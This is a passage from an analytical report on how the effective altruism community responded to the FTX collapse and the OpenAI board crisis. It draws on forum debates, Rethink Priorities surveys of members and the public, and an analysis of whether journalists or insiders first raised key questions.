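He agreed that EA had made mistakes both times. But he thought the right level of suspicion towards a chief executive lay somewhere in between, and that people could find it only by studying many cases. If they reacted as strongly as possible to each scandal, they would swing between the two mistakes.

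This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the FTX lessons caused the mistakes at OpenAI. McCauley was a trustee of EV UK when its lawyers were urging everyone to keep quiet, and that experience may have influenced how she handled the firing, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### Replies to Alexander

One commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked how many billion-dollar, EA-motivated frauds Alexander had expected per decade before FTX. The commenter saw "a bit of sleight of hand" in his argument because he did the math for pandemics, then applied the conclusion to a case where he had not done it.

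The same method gives a very different result with different starting beliefs. Suppose that in 2021 you were 90% confident that the chance of such a fraud in any decade was 1%, and 10% confident that it was 20%, for an overall estimate of about 3%. Out of 1,000 decades, you would expect 9 frauds in the 900 where the chance was 1%, and 20 in the 100 where it was 20%. Since 20 of the 29 frauds come from the second group, after FTX you would be about 69% confident in the higher figure. Your estimate for the next decade would rise to about 14%, nearly five times the original estimate. These numbers are invented, but they are probably closer to what most people in EA believed than an even split between 33% and 10%. The collapse blindsided even Toby Ord, who had been watching for problems with the movement's new wealth. FTX may therefore fall under Alexander's own exception for events that people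 thought very unlikely.

Other commenters argued that people can learn more from an event than how often such events happen. One imagined a shop whose owner believes that thieves take about $200 of goods a day, because that is what the evening stock check finds missing. If the owner then catches someone who has taken $500 of goods that didn't show up as missing in the check, the owner mainly learns that the check doesn't work, so losses could be many times higher than anyone thought. The same commenter said that a community shouldn't think much worse of itself after learning of a few ordinary cases of harassment, but should if it learns that its leaders covered up serious abuse.

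This is the best reply to Alexander, and it fits FTX well. The reviews after the collapse found basic faults in how EV handled money and conflicts of interest, which would have been worth knowing no matter how rarely donors commit fraud. Another commenter noted that dramatic events produce far more evidence than ordinary ones, so they are a good opportunity to check old assumptions. That was true of OpenAI, where the firing eventually led to sworn testimony about how the board had worked.

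Alexander's lessons also conflict less when you consider the conditions in which each applies. People who had left Alameda gave their warnings in private, and those who heard them could have kept Bankman-Fried at a distance without proving anything. OpenAI's directors publicly accused Altman of a lack of candour when they fired him, which calls for much stronger evidence. A company can also need both a stronger board than FTX's and a more skilful one than OpenAI's. FTX had nobody to check its founder, while OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Altman but too little experience and too few allies to make the decision last.

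The advice on speaking publicly depends on who is listening and how soon they will act. EV's lawyers worried that creditors might use its statements in court months later, while OpenAI's board had a weekend to persuade employees. Wei Dai had already suggested combining principle and strategy by being more principled in general but playing politics better when necessary. But Alexander's point about judgment still holds, because people in a crisis have to work out quickly which conditions apply, and two scandals have given them little practice at it.

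### After the court evidence

Sutskever's deposition revived the discussion in November 2025. In *New Things Have Come To Light*, Mowshowitz maintained his original view that the attempt to fire Altman had been mostly about ordinary business issues and not AI safety. He thought Altman had a severe problem with lying and manipulation, even compared with other executives, but would still not replace him with a typical alternative.

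One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter thought the deposition made Sutskever look bad. Another said it made the crisis sound like a typical break-up between co-founders, unusual mainly because the company reversed its decision quickly and the details became public. On that view, EA mattered much less than many people assumed in 2023.

Mowshowitz wrote this before McCauley testified in May 2026. She linked the board's doubts to AI safety, which makes the conflict harder to describe as an ordinary business dispute. It is unclear how much either forum discussed the trial. The trial may have given regular readers little reason to change their verdicts, because the criticisms of Altman were not new, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) noted. Anyone who had followed gwern's comments in 2023 would have recognised most of these criticisms.

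## Surveys of what community members thought

Most of the people quoted so far ran EA organisations, had left them, or argued about them on the forums. The best evidence of what other members thought comes from surveys by Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement. In December 2022, 47% of respondents wanted the community to spend significant time reflecting on FTX, even at the expense of its other work, and 37% did not. Average satisfaction with the community had almost returned to its old level by 2024. It is unclear whether trust in leaders and organisations also recovered, because nobody appears to have published a measurement of it from after January 2024.

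### The December 2022 survey

Rethink Priorities had already opened its 2022 EA Survey, a questionnaire for the movement's members, when FTX collapsed. In December, working with CEA, it added a section about the crisis and offered a separate form to people who had already finished the survey. Both closed on 1 January 2023, after 1,012 people had answered the new section and 300 had used the separate form. Willem Sleegers and David Moss of Rethink Priorities published the results in March 2023 as *FTX community response survey results*.

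Respondents rated their current satisfaction with the community out of 10 and, from memory, their satisfaction at the start of November. The average was 0.54 points lower after the collapse, and the median fell from 8 to 7. Later summaries gave the drop as 0.5 to 1 point, which makes the change in the average sound larger than it was.

Sleegers and Moss called the drop small. One reader disagreed, arguing that scores on such scales are nearly always between about 7 and 9.5, because people who would give a 3 have usually left. Half a point is therefore a large part of the range people use. Another commenter looked at the 951 people who had given both satisfaction scores. The score fell for 43% of them, stayed the same for 53% and rose for 4%. Two-thirds of the decreases were of a single point.

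The results on trust were worse for the movement's leaders than for its organisations. Among respondents, 31% had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leadership, not counting people at FTX and Alameda. Large majorities still tended to trust Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and CEA, with Open Philanthropy the most trusted and CEA the least. But 58% said the crisis had given them concerns about organisations of this kind, 48% about those organisations' leaders, and only 25% about EA's principles. People can have concerns about an organisation they still trust, so one commenter went too far in reading figures like these as half the community losing trust in its main organisations.

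The most involved members had more concerns than other members about the organisations and their leaders, and fewer about the principles. They also trusted CEA and 80,000 Hours less than moderately involved members did. This counts against the idea that distrust came mainly from people who didn't know the organisations well.

People who prioritized long-term risks, including AI, were less concerned on every question. They are the closest group in the data to the AI safety community, which nobody appears to have surveyed separately about either scandal.

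### How much reflection members wanted

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The community has responded well to the crisis so far | 47% | 21% |
| It should spend significant time reflecting and responding, at the cost of other priorities | 47% | 37% |
| I want the community to look very different as a result | 39% | 42% |

The statement about reflection included a trade-off, so 47% is a stronger result than it would have been without one. The wording may also have put some people off. One respondent found phrases like "very different" too strong and so avoided the ends of the scale.

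Support for reflection was higher among people who prioritized global poverty and mental health, and lower among men. It was unrelated to prioritizing long-term risks, though people who prioritized those risks had less desire for the community to look very different.

The survey did not ask whether there should be an independent inquiry. Some of the 47% may have wanted one, but others may have been content with forum posts or better policies at CEA. In response to an open question, 411 people described what they wanted to happen in the next few months. A commenter on a later survey took the December results as a call for more transparency, reflection and postmortems. Sleegers and Moss warned that counting the people who suggested an action unprompted could understate support for it.

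### Who answered and who wrote the questions

People who had left the movement in disgust were unlikely to fill in its survey, but angry members who stayed may have been especially keen to answer, so the results could understate or overstate discontent. The survey also reaches committed members more easily than casual ones.

About 80% of the people invited to answer the new FTX section agreed to, compared with 83% who had agreed to answer optional questions before it existed. This is some evidence that the topic did not greatly change who responded. The results from the separate form are more doubtful. More than 2,000 people must have finished the main survey before the new questions appeared, but only 300 filled in the form, and those 300 may have had unusually strong feelings about FTX.

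CEA helped to produce a survey that measured trust in CEA, but there is little sign that this softened the findings, since Rethink Priorities reported that CEA came out worst of the three organisations. However, the summary at the top of the results was more favourable than some of the figures below it. It left out that 38% of respondents were less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly because of the crisis. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023), published anonymously, called this finding "woefully under-discussed".

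The timing probably made the results milder too. Respondents answered before TIME reported that EA leaders had received warnings about Bankman-Fried, and before allegations of sexual misconduct against a trustee of EV UK became public. One reader expected that the same survey would have had significantly worse results in March 2023.

### Whether satisfaction and trust recovered

Rethink Priorities ran a smaller follow-up survey between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. It emailed earlier respondents who had agreed to further surveys, advertised the survey on the EA Forum, and got 398 responses. *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports the results. Together with figures from *EA Survey 2022* and the next full survey, these results give a rough picture of satisfaction over four years.

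| When people answered | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.26 |
| Late 2022, after the collapse | 6.95 (6.99 in the follow-up report) |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| 2024 | 7.11 |

Satisfaction was therefore lower a year after the collapse than just after it. Yet respondents to the follow-up thought it had risen, because they recalled being less satisfied shortly after FTX collapsed than they were now. This calls for some caution about the 0.54-point drop in the first survey, which also relied on memory, though only of the previous month or two. But scores that people gave at the time also fell after the collapse, so the drop was probably real.

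By 2024 the average was close to its 2020 level, but the people FTX had upset may not have felt better. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, about 40% fewer than in 2022, and some of those missing may have been unhappy members who had left. Newcomers also raised the average. People who joined in 2024 gave an average rating of 7.55, compared with 6.25 from those involved since before 2010.

Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had also fallen between 2022 and the follow-up. Trust in 80,000 Hours appeared to fall too, but the result was too uncertain to establish a decline. Most respondents still trusted all three organisations, though trust in CEA was nearly a full standard deviation lower than trust in 80,000 Hours, which is a large gap.

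In the same survey, 41% of respondents agreed that EA had a "vacuum of leadership" and 22% disagreed. In the comments, one of the researchers said they put little weight on this result because the question was somewhat leading and dissatisfied people might agree with it whatever their complaint.

FTX cannot explain all of this decline. Among dissatisfied respondents who described their reasons, 13% named FTX as a very important one, while 22% named the movement's choice of causes and 20% named its leadership. Complaints about leadership may have included how leaders handled FTX.

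The most recent figures come from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which reported that engagement with its programmes grew by 20–25% in the first year of its strategy for 2025 and 2026, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence that the movement was growing again, but people can attend a conference or join an online course without trusting the organisers much.

### Whether the public connected EA with FTX

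Many members acted as if the movement's name had become a liability. In the follow-up, 31% said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas and projects, and another 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA. Some may have done so because they were disappointed themselves, rather than because they feared what others would think.

Most of the public had no opinion of effective altruism (EA) for FTX's collapse to change. Ben West, a former Alameda employee who was CEA's interim managing director in 2023, collected the evidence that June in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023). In a survey of university students between November 2022 and February 2023, 233 had come across EA, and only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA was or where they had heard of it. Among American adults who knew of EA, about 99% did not mention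 FTX. University group organizers did not seem alarmed either. They rated their worry about how their group was perceived on campus at 3.8 out of 10, and only two brought up FTX, both to say they had seen no effect.

West concluded that FTX had not changed attitudes to EA much overall. His evidence supports this for the general public, but the questions could easily miss people whose opinion of EA had worsened. Asked how they first heard of EA, a student who learned of it from a friend in 2021 and stopped liking it after FTX would truthfully answer "from a friend". One commenter suggested asking people whether they had any concerns about EA.

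Rethink Priorities measured opinion more directly in later surveys. Between February and April 2025, it questioned about 5,600 American adults. About 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Judging by how people explained effective altruism, only 1–2% really knew of it. Of those, 65–70% had a positive view and 20–28% a negative one.

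Among the small group who could clearly explain EA, people who had heard of FTX rated EA 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 for those who had not. In the previous wave, in 2024, all nine people who mentioned FTX when explaining EA viewed the movement negatively, and they made up more than half of everyone with a negative view. These comparisons rest on very few people, and those who follow financial scandals may differ in other ways from those who don't. The simplest reading is that FTX badly damaged EA's reputation among people who knew about both, but that very few people did. The damage may be fading, since the share of adults who had heard of FTX fell from 19% to 16% between the two waves.

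Such surveys provide little information about the people whose opinion probably matters most to EA. When a commenter asked about Bay Area technology workers, machine learning researchers and academics at top universities, West knew of no plans to survey them. He had heard that people working in policy were unusually shaken by FTX, though he guessed that they, too, overestimated how much outsiders cared. Another forum user told him that November that most people only form an opinion of EA when its decisions start to affect them. The OpenAI staff who discussed distancing their company from the movement after FTX would be a tiny share of any national poll, but their opinion may have mattered more than that of thousands of members of the public.

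*How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* looked at what people did and found a clearer decline. New pledges with the EA group Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away part of their income, were about 70% below their 2022 rate. The EA newsletter went from gaining around 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. The anonymous author thought this supported the gloomier reading of the surveys. It may, but the declines could also reflect the loss of FTX's funding for outreach and the fading of the extra attention that publicity for MacAskill's 2022 book had attracted just before the collapse. Figures from 80,000 Hours showed no big effect.

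### Almost nothing on the OpenAI crisis

No comparable survey about the OpenAI board crisis appears to exist. The follow-up opened less than three weeks after Altman's return, but it had no section on the crisis like the one on FTX. The only figure comes from the open question about dissatisfaction, where 4% of those who gave reasons named OpenAI as a very important one, about a third as many as named FTX. Moss and colleagues noted that recent events are easier to remember, which should have made respondents more likely to name OpenAI than FTX, which had collapsed the year before.

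This suggests that few members were unhappy with the EA community because of the firing. But some who thought the board had acted disastrously may not have blamed EA, while others may have approved of the firing and been unhappy about how EA responded. In national surveys, 62% of American adults had heard of OpenAI by early 2025, but Rethink Priorities did not report whether they connected it with EA.

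### What members asked for and what they got

When members asked for more reflection in December 2022, EV's staff still needed approval to say almost anything publicly about FTX. Six months later, a commenter told West that leaders had stopped communicating and that no major changes were visible. West agreed that some people had been slow to speak, and said this was partly why he had organised two weeks of forum posts about the movement's strategy.

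By the time of the follow-up, Wise's group had published its advice on reforms, and EV announced the result of the Mintz investigation two days after the survey opened. Even so, 46% of respondents wanted the community to change more than it had since FTX, while 26% did not. One reader took the follow-up as evidence that members were unimpressed by the few public postmortems. That is plausible but goes beyond what the survey asked. Respondents who wanted more change might have been thinking of the movement's focus on AI or of who ran CEA.

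The fullest accounts came out later, MacAskill's in April 2024 and Robinson's in October. Nobody appears to have asked members since then whether these accounts were the kind of reflection they had wanted.

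## Did journalists and critics set the questions?

The surveys show that many members wanted more reflection on FTX, but not who decided what it should cover. Journalists reported several of the most damaging facts about EA's leaders, and those reports could have set the questions. But on the day FTX went bankrupt, members were already asking who had known about Bankman-Fried's earlier conduct, a week before Semafor reported that trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism had discussed it in 2018.

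### Four signs of outside influence

If journalists or critics set the questions for an inside account, some of these signs should be visible:

- The question appeared in the press before anyone in the community asked it in public.
- The inside account cites the press report.
- It keeps the report's terms instead of describing the matter in its own way.
- Its scope stops where the report's did, although the author could have gone further.

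The order of publication is the most useful evidence of whether journalists and critics set the questions, since nobody can take a question from an article that doesn't exist yet. Citation is weak evidence, because a careful writer will cite the best available source even for a question they would have asked anyway. It is stronger evidence if an internal inquiry stops at the same point as the press coverage, because people who follow their own curiosity and know more than the reporter did have little reason to stop there.

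The same signs could have three other explanations. The question may have been obvious to everyone, and journalists published it first. If so, forum users should have been asking it at about the same time without citing any article. Insiders may have given the question to the journalist, which can be checked by looking at the article's sources. Or lawyers and regulators may have imposed it, as they did with much of what EV asked Mintz to investigate.

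### Where one critic's questions came from

The anonymous July 2024 post *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* is a good place to look for the first sign, because it lists open questions and gives sources for many of them. Its lists contain 27 lines, of which four are headings and 23 are questions.

The following tally was compiled for this report. Each question is assigned to the earliest public source found that asked it or made the claim it depends on, provided the claim was about Bankman-Fried, his companies or EA's leaders. Forum posts, organisations' own websites and public statements by members count as community sources, as does the July 2024 post if no earlier source was found. A question with several parts is assigned based on its most specific part.

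Two sources that the post does not cite affect the result. *Some important questions for the EA Leadership* (Deogin, 2022), posted on the EA Forum on 16 November 2022, put ten questions to the movement's leaders, including whether people had known that Bankman-Fried's frugal image was false. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported on the 2018 walkout at Alameda and mentioned that the company's first investors included people from EA. Fox Business republished the article as *Early Alameda staffers quit after battling Sam Bankman-Fried over risk, compliance concerns*.

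| Earliest source found | Number | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|
| The community | 12 | Which organisations Bankman-Fried and his colleagues gave to or worked for; how else EA promoted them; what other ties existed; which leaders knew of warning signs; how many had moral concerns; who knew he did not live frugally; what checks Beckstead made for the Future Fund; who shared Kagan's concerns; what Mintz's remit was; what changed because of Mintz; what governance reforms followed; whether any leader lost a job or received a reprimand |
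| TIME | 3 | Whether leaders knew of inappropriate relationships; what ethical concerns MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky heard; whether Mac Aulay accepts MacAskill's account of their heated conversation |
| The New Yorker | 2 | Who saw the July 2022 Slack warning and acted on it; whether anyone alerted CEA's communications team |
| Semafor | 2 | Whether CEA assessed Bankman-Fried's conduct; whether EV followed its policy on checking donors |
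| The Wall Street Journal, in Fox Business | 1 | Whether EA leaders vouched for Alameda to its first investors |
| CoinDesk | 1 | Whether members knew how entangled FTX and Alameda were |
| Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* | 1 | Whether CEA's leaders knew that Bankman-Fried was already planning Alameda when he joined CEA |
| A profile by Sequoia, an investor in FTX | 1 | Whether MacAskill helped Bankman-Fried get his internship at Jane Street |

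The community was the first to raise 12 of the questions, and outsiders were the first to raise 11. Court evidence was not the first source for any of them. A few of these attributions are debatable. The question about donations is credited to the community because 80,000 Hours had listed Bankman-Fried as a donor on its website by 2017, but it could be credited to Lewis, whose book revealed the gifts to CEA. Two questions credited to the press could be credited to the community instead, because forum users had already described the Alameda dispute and the ethical complaints in general terms. Depending on these choices, the community was first on between 11 and 14 questions.

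The split is even overall but varies by subject. Five of the community's 12 questions are about EV's investigation and reforms after the collapse. Outsiders were the first to ask 11 of the 18 questions about earlier events. Reporters therefore had more influence over members' questions about the past than over their questions about reform.

Even about the past, though, reporters got much of their information from insiders. Seven of the 11 outside questions, including all those from TIME and the New Yorker, depend on what people in the movement or former Alameda employees told journalists.

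The choice of post also makes the press look more important than it was. The author set out to compare what leaders had said with "credible media reports", so many of the questions were bound to come from those reports.

Outside sources had already partly answered two of the questions. The Journal reported that Mac Aulay, who had recently run CEA, had recruited Alameda's EA investors. On the internship, Sequoia's profile said that MacAskill suggested Jane Street. But according to the London Review of Books' review of Lewis's *Going Infinite*, MacAskill's first email to Bankman-Fried arrived out of the blue at about the time Jane Street made its offer. That fits better with MacAskill's account, in which Bankman-Fried told him about the internship at a later meeting.

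### Seven questions with other priorities

Under Bensinger's 2024 post asking why nobody had investigated, a commenter proposed seven questions of their own:

- Did Bankman-Fried show signs of dishonesty as a student, and if so, why did EAs there not think badly of him?
- How far did EA shape his values, and could a version of EA that put more emphasis on integrity have prevented FTX?
- Did the EAs who helped to start Alameda have doubts about how he would run it, and were they right to leave?
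- Why did the warning from those who left not spread?
- Were Alameda and FTX ever very profitable, once you allow for the rise in crypto prices?
- Did his belief in linear returns to donations lead him to take too much risk?
- Why did the press come to have such a low opinion of EA?

The sixth question needs some explanation. Someone who believes in linear returns thinks that a second billion dollars does as much good as the first. For them, an even chance of doubling a fortune or losing it all is as good as keeping it, and slightly better odds make the bet attractive. Most people in EA thought that returns diminish, because donors fund the best projects first. That makes the even bet a bad one, since the extra billion would do less good than the billion at risk.

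These questions are mostly about ideas and competence, and none depends on a revelation in TIME, the New Yorker or Semafor. The closest is the question about the warning from Alameda, for which the commenter cited a public statement by Mac Aulay. The commenter asked whether a community can spread such warnings without overloading people with gossip, rather than which leaders had heard her. The last question is about the press itself. The commenter had searched for news about effective altruism and found that around 90% of the articles were negative and none were positive.

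Both lists date from 2024, when the main reports had been public for at least a year. Members who had seen the same coverage could still choose very different questions.

### How the Alameda warnings became a public question

In November 2022, comments on the resignation statement by Beckstead and colleagues first raised the question of who had known what. TIME's article on the warnings that EA's leaders had received, which otherwise looks like the clearest case of journalists setting the agenda, came out in March 2023.

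On 11 November 2022 a reader there asked about Kerry Vaughan's claim on Twitter that EA and FTX had covered up earlier unethical behaviour by Bankman-Fried. Vaughan explained the next day that friends of his had worked at Alameda in its first months, and that many of them had left together over Bankman-Fried's risk-taking, careless handling of money and refusal to honour an agreement about who owned the firm. Vaughan believed that this had circulated widely among EA's leaders and that some of the Future Fund's staff knew. He did not accuse them of knowing about the fraud.

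Former employees then argued about the details. One, posting as ftxthrowaway, thought Vaughan's summary was inaccurate and that Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk was obvious to anyone who had heard him on a podcast. Another, nbouscal, apparently the engineer Naia Bouscal, replied that the worst problem had been his "flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards", and admitted to having had one of the most negative opinions of him at Alameda. Vaughan and nbouscal had also believed that those who left had signed agreements not to criticise the firm. Two others who had left said there was no such clause, and nbouscal accepted that the belief was probably mistaken.

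The press added to the story in stages. Semafor reported on 18 November that CEA's trustees had taken no action over the allegations. The Journal's report, in Fox Business, quoted Bouscal by name and said that some of those who left had told investors and EA members about their concerns, though the Journal could not determine how detailed the warnings had been. The report also quoted 2018 documents in which Bankman-Fried conceded that "no one was ultimately making sure that our trading and accounting were OK."

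TIME answered the question the Journal had left open, naming three of the people who had received warnings, describing what they had heard and quoting from documents. Bouscal was again a named source. Insiders had raised the question in public, some of them helped journalists investigate it, and the reporting brought it back to the community with far more evidence.

Ben West, the former Alameda employee, had wanted to write about Bankman-Fried but found it hard because "there weren't specific things I could react to". In *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, he thanked TIME for providing some and answered its quotations one by one.

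One of TIME's sources had described Bankman-Fried threatening to destroy a critic, but Bankman-Fried had let West tell potential recruits why they shouldn't join. When West quit, Alameda paid him the value of his shares in cash, even though no one had signed the paperwork for them. But West agreed that Alameda's accounts had been bad and thought he could have done better at predicting that FTX's would be too.

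West's reply shows two of the signs of outside influence, since he cited the TIME article and largely worked within its terms. But he went beyond it at the end, arguing that relying on people to notice warning signs is fragile and that he would prefer checks on donors that run by default. His readers moved further from the article's subject, to FTX's investors, its regulators and the auditors who had not examined its internal controls. One thought such people were about a thousand times more likely than EAs outside Alameda to have known something or been negligent.

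Six days after TIME's article, Karnofsky admitted that he had had concerns. The timing suggests that the article prompted him, but he had said in November that he would wait weeks or months before giving his views, so he may have been about to write anyway. In a later statement, quoted in *We need an independent investigation*, he said that he had heard from some of the people who left Alameda what had gone wrong, and that some of this felt "regrettable in hindsight". This supports part of TIME's report.

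TIME also asked whether money had made leaders discount the warnings, a question insiders pursued less. It calculated that the Future Fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, $13.9 million to CEA and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute. A former colleague of his attributed the leaders' behaviour to "greed for access to a bunch of money".

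None of the 23 questions is directly about this. The closest is how much Bankman-Fried's donations had mattered to the organisations that received them. The post does say in a footnote that MacAskill's lesson about watching people's incentives should have included his own. If TIME had set the questions, its most damaging explanation would surely have been more prominent.

### The Slack warning

The New Yorker has a better claim to have set a question, because outsiders could not have asked about the July 2022 Slack warning until the magazine reported it that December. According to the magazine's source, the few replies to the warning mostly amounted to "thanks for the flag".

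Yet the forum discussion under *Insider EA content in Gideon Lewis-Kraus's recent New Yorker* was largely about messages leaked to a journalist. One commenter was angry that a member of the group had leaked them, and predicted that people in EA would become less honest with one another in private. Another was more uncomfortable that leaders had an invitation-only gathering and a private channel where they discussed threats to the movement's reputation. They argued at length over whether the leak counted as whistleblowing. The first commenter pointed out that under British law, people who go to journalists are protected only in serious cases, and thought that anyone who knew of a crime should try the authorities first.

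A few readers did discuss the warning. One found the lack of response unremarkable because every prominent person attracts vague accusations. Another thought the walkout at Alameda should have worried people more than any single message. Bankman-Fried's interview with 80,000 Hours had covered the walkout, mostly as an example of recovering from hardship.

Hardly anyone in that discussion asked who had seen the message and what they had done. The July 2024 post raised the question again more than a year and a half later, and also raised one the magazine had not, which was whether anyone had told CEA's communications team. The New Yorker had supplied the original question but did not get members to take it up. This suggests a limit to agenda-setting, since readers may accept that a subject matters and still discuss the part that affects them most, which here was whether their own messages might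 leak.

### The misconduct allegations

A press report led more directly to an inquiry in February 2023, when TIME published another article about the movement. Its headline said women accused the movement of "a toxic culture of sexual harassment and abuse". EV's boards then hired an outside law firm to examine a trustee's conduct and how CEA's community health team had responded to it.

The team had known of concerns since 2021, so CEA did not learn of them from the journalists. A few colleagues had handled the matter privately, but after publication EV brought in a law firm and reported to the Charity Commission.

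EV probably would not have hired outside lawyers in the same month without the article, since the original complaint was about two years old. Other factors explain part of its response, though. EV said it was already reviewing its misconduct policies, and it had to report serious incidents to the Commission regardless of press interest.

The press had more influence over when an organisation investigated than over what it investigated. TIME's headline was about the culture of a whole movement, while EV's inquiry examined one trustee and one team. EV had clear responsibility for those, and nobody had the authority to investigate the rest.

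### Questions that members raised first

On 14 November 2022, three days after the bankruptcy, *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within EA* argued that the collapse was part of a pattern of weak governance that had persisted in EA organisations since the movement began. Its author claimed no inside knowledge. The Charity Commission and Robinson, neither of whom needed a newspaper to suggest the subject, both later documented weaknesses of this kind at EV.

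Another forum post that month listed what members could have noticed in advance. For example, about half of Alameda's staff had left at once, and Bankman-Fried's fortune made up a very large share of the money available to EA. The post suggested that spending $10 million on investigating such risks would have been worthwhile even if it had uncovered only this case. A reader objected that this was hindsight, because investigators would also have had to look at many other things with a similar chance of going wrong.

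Seven of Deogin's ten questions were about matters other than Bankman-Fried or his fund, such as who attended a private annual meeting of the movement's leaders and whether critics of EA had been less likely to get grants. Oliver Habryka answered some of the questions in the thread. He described the annual meeting as a loosely organised retreat at which, as far as he could tell, people made basically no decisions.

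The Washington Post linked to Deogin's list in an article about EA and Bankman-Fried. The article also quoted Carla Zoe Cremer, a former research scholar at an Oxford institute close to the movement, who thought EA was accumulating power before it knew what to do with it. Deogin had asked why MacAskill had not adopted Cremer's proposals for reform. The link is weak evidence that the list influenced the article, since reporters were probably talking to Cremer anyway, but it shows that journalists and forum users were reading each other's work.

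The Washington Post's editorial board later credited most members of EA with "serious reflection about the flaws in their thinking". The forum post *WaPo Editorial Board* said that forum participants deserved this praise more than leaders did. Members had already been complaining about their leaders' silence. About three months after FTX collapsed, Young wrote in *Nathan Young's Shortform* that there had been "no kind of leadership comment". When someone suggested that lawyers were the reason, Habryka replied that he was fairly sure there was no longer a strong legal reason for silence. This exchange took place before TIME published its article on the warnings, so leaders were under pressure from their own community as well as from reporters.

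### The OpenAI crisis

Insiders also quickly asked about EA's part in Altman's firing. The next day, before Fortune compared Altman's case with Bankman-Fried's, a forum commenter pointed out that two directors, Toner and McCauley, had ties to the movement. Anyone who knew their careers could have made the connection, so the question was an obvious one.

The other signs of press influence are stronger for the OpenAI crisis than for FTX. Forum users depended on newspapers for nearly every new fact about Altman's firing. Some also adopted the press's framing and argued over whether "EAs" had lost control of the board, which assumed that the movement had controlled it.

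Much of the discussion, like the reporting, was limited to what happened in the boardroom. Wei Dai went further and asked about EA's earlier support for Altman. Open Philanthropy could have answered that question better than any reporter, but there is no sign that it tried to do so publicly.

Journalists were only partly responsible for this. After the OpenAI board fired Sam Altman, the people with first-hand knowledge mostly kept quiet, so forum users had little to discuss besides newspaper reports. More inside information was available after FTX collapsed, because former Alameda staff could describe what they had seen and Effective Ventures had its own records.

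Musk influenced later discussion more than any other outsider. His lawyers' deposition of Sutskever revived the argument on LessWrong in November 2025. The lawyers were trying to win a lawsuit, and the deposition was about Altman's honesty and the board's conduct. It included little about what EA's funders had hoped to gain from their involvement with OpenAI, except where OpenAI's lawyer brought up Toner's connections.

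### Bankman-Fried and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, critics in the press linked Bankman-Fried and EA to another AI company, Anthropic. Some of the links are real, including FTX's investment in the company and Karnofsky's marriage to its president, Daniela Amodei.

The FTX investment is a poor basis for criticism, because selling shares to a fraudster is not evidence of knowing about the fraud. Karnofsky's marriage raises a more serious question, because he led the largest funder of AI safety work while his wife was helping to run a company with a strong interest in that work. The marriage doesn't show that any particular grant was improper, but the funder should be able to explain how it handled the conflict.

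Others had brought up the marriage before the 2026 critics did. In the post-FTX forum discussion of missed warning signs, a commenter used it as an example of how relationships could affect judgment in AI safety. The commenter inferred that the marriage had probably given Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother and Anthropic's chief executive, more influence on Open Philanthropy's views, but offered no example of a decision that this had changed. OpenAI's lawyer raised the marriage much later, when questioning Sutskever in October 2025.

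No EA organisation appears to have published an account of these ties in response to the 2026 criticism. As with OpenAI, none is legally obliged to, and leaders may think that replying to an attack that relies on Bankman-Fried's name would only spread it. The earlier commenter had previously drafted similar posts but did not publish them for fear of a backlash.

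## Questions that received little or no examination

Years later, it is hard to tell a question that nobody thought of from one that somebody drafted but never posted. In November 2022 an anonymous member of the movement wrote a long review of how EA might have contributed to Bankman-Fried's crimes, but kept it in a private document until April 2024, so a search of the EA Forum before then would not have found it.

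It is risky to claim that a community never asked a question. Members may have discussed it privately, and even a careful search will miss some comments on posts about other subjects. They may also have considered the question and decided, perhaps rightly, that it wasn't worth their time. In this table, "not found" means only that the search found no public attempt to examine the question.

| Question | Status | Fullest treatment by insiders |
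|---|---|---|
| Did the community help to start the race between AI companies? | Asked but unanswered | Forum threads about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI |
| Did EA's ideas about risk contribute to the FTX fraud? | Asked and partly answered | The anonymous review of April 2024 |
| Is it safe to depend on a few donors from the AI industry? | Asked but unanswered | Forum discussions before Anthropic sold shares to the public |
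| Were the decisions that turned out well made any better than those that failed? | Not found | Scattered comments |

The scandals may have crowded these questions out. But if people were already neglecting a question before FTX collapsed in November 2022, the collapse cannot have started the neglect.

### Whether the community helped to start the AI race

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it was giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky would join the board, visit the office about once a week and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over how that went than any group working only on risk.

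Open Philanthropy also said it would review the grant informally every year and more thoroughly at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewal. The main questions would be whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing the risks of AI, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published its in-depth review of its three-year OpenAI grant. Magnuson (2022) asked about it in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?* on 4 July 2022, after searching Open Philanthropy's website and the forum. Magnuson wondered whether Open Philanthropy had reached an unfavourable conclusion, since it seemed to have made no further grants to OpenAI. A reply suggested instead that OpenAI had less need for donations because it had started taking money from investors in 2019.

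The review was due in 2020. Four months before FTX collapsed, Magnuson noticed that Open Philanthropy had not published it, so neither scandal can explain why it was missing at that point.

Insiders have answered parts of the question in forum comments. One, who had reread correspondence from the time and talked to Karnofsky, was certain that OpenAI would have existed without the grant. This person thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money and turned to investors sooner without it, so the grant may even have slowed the race.

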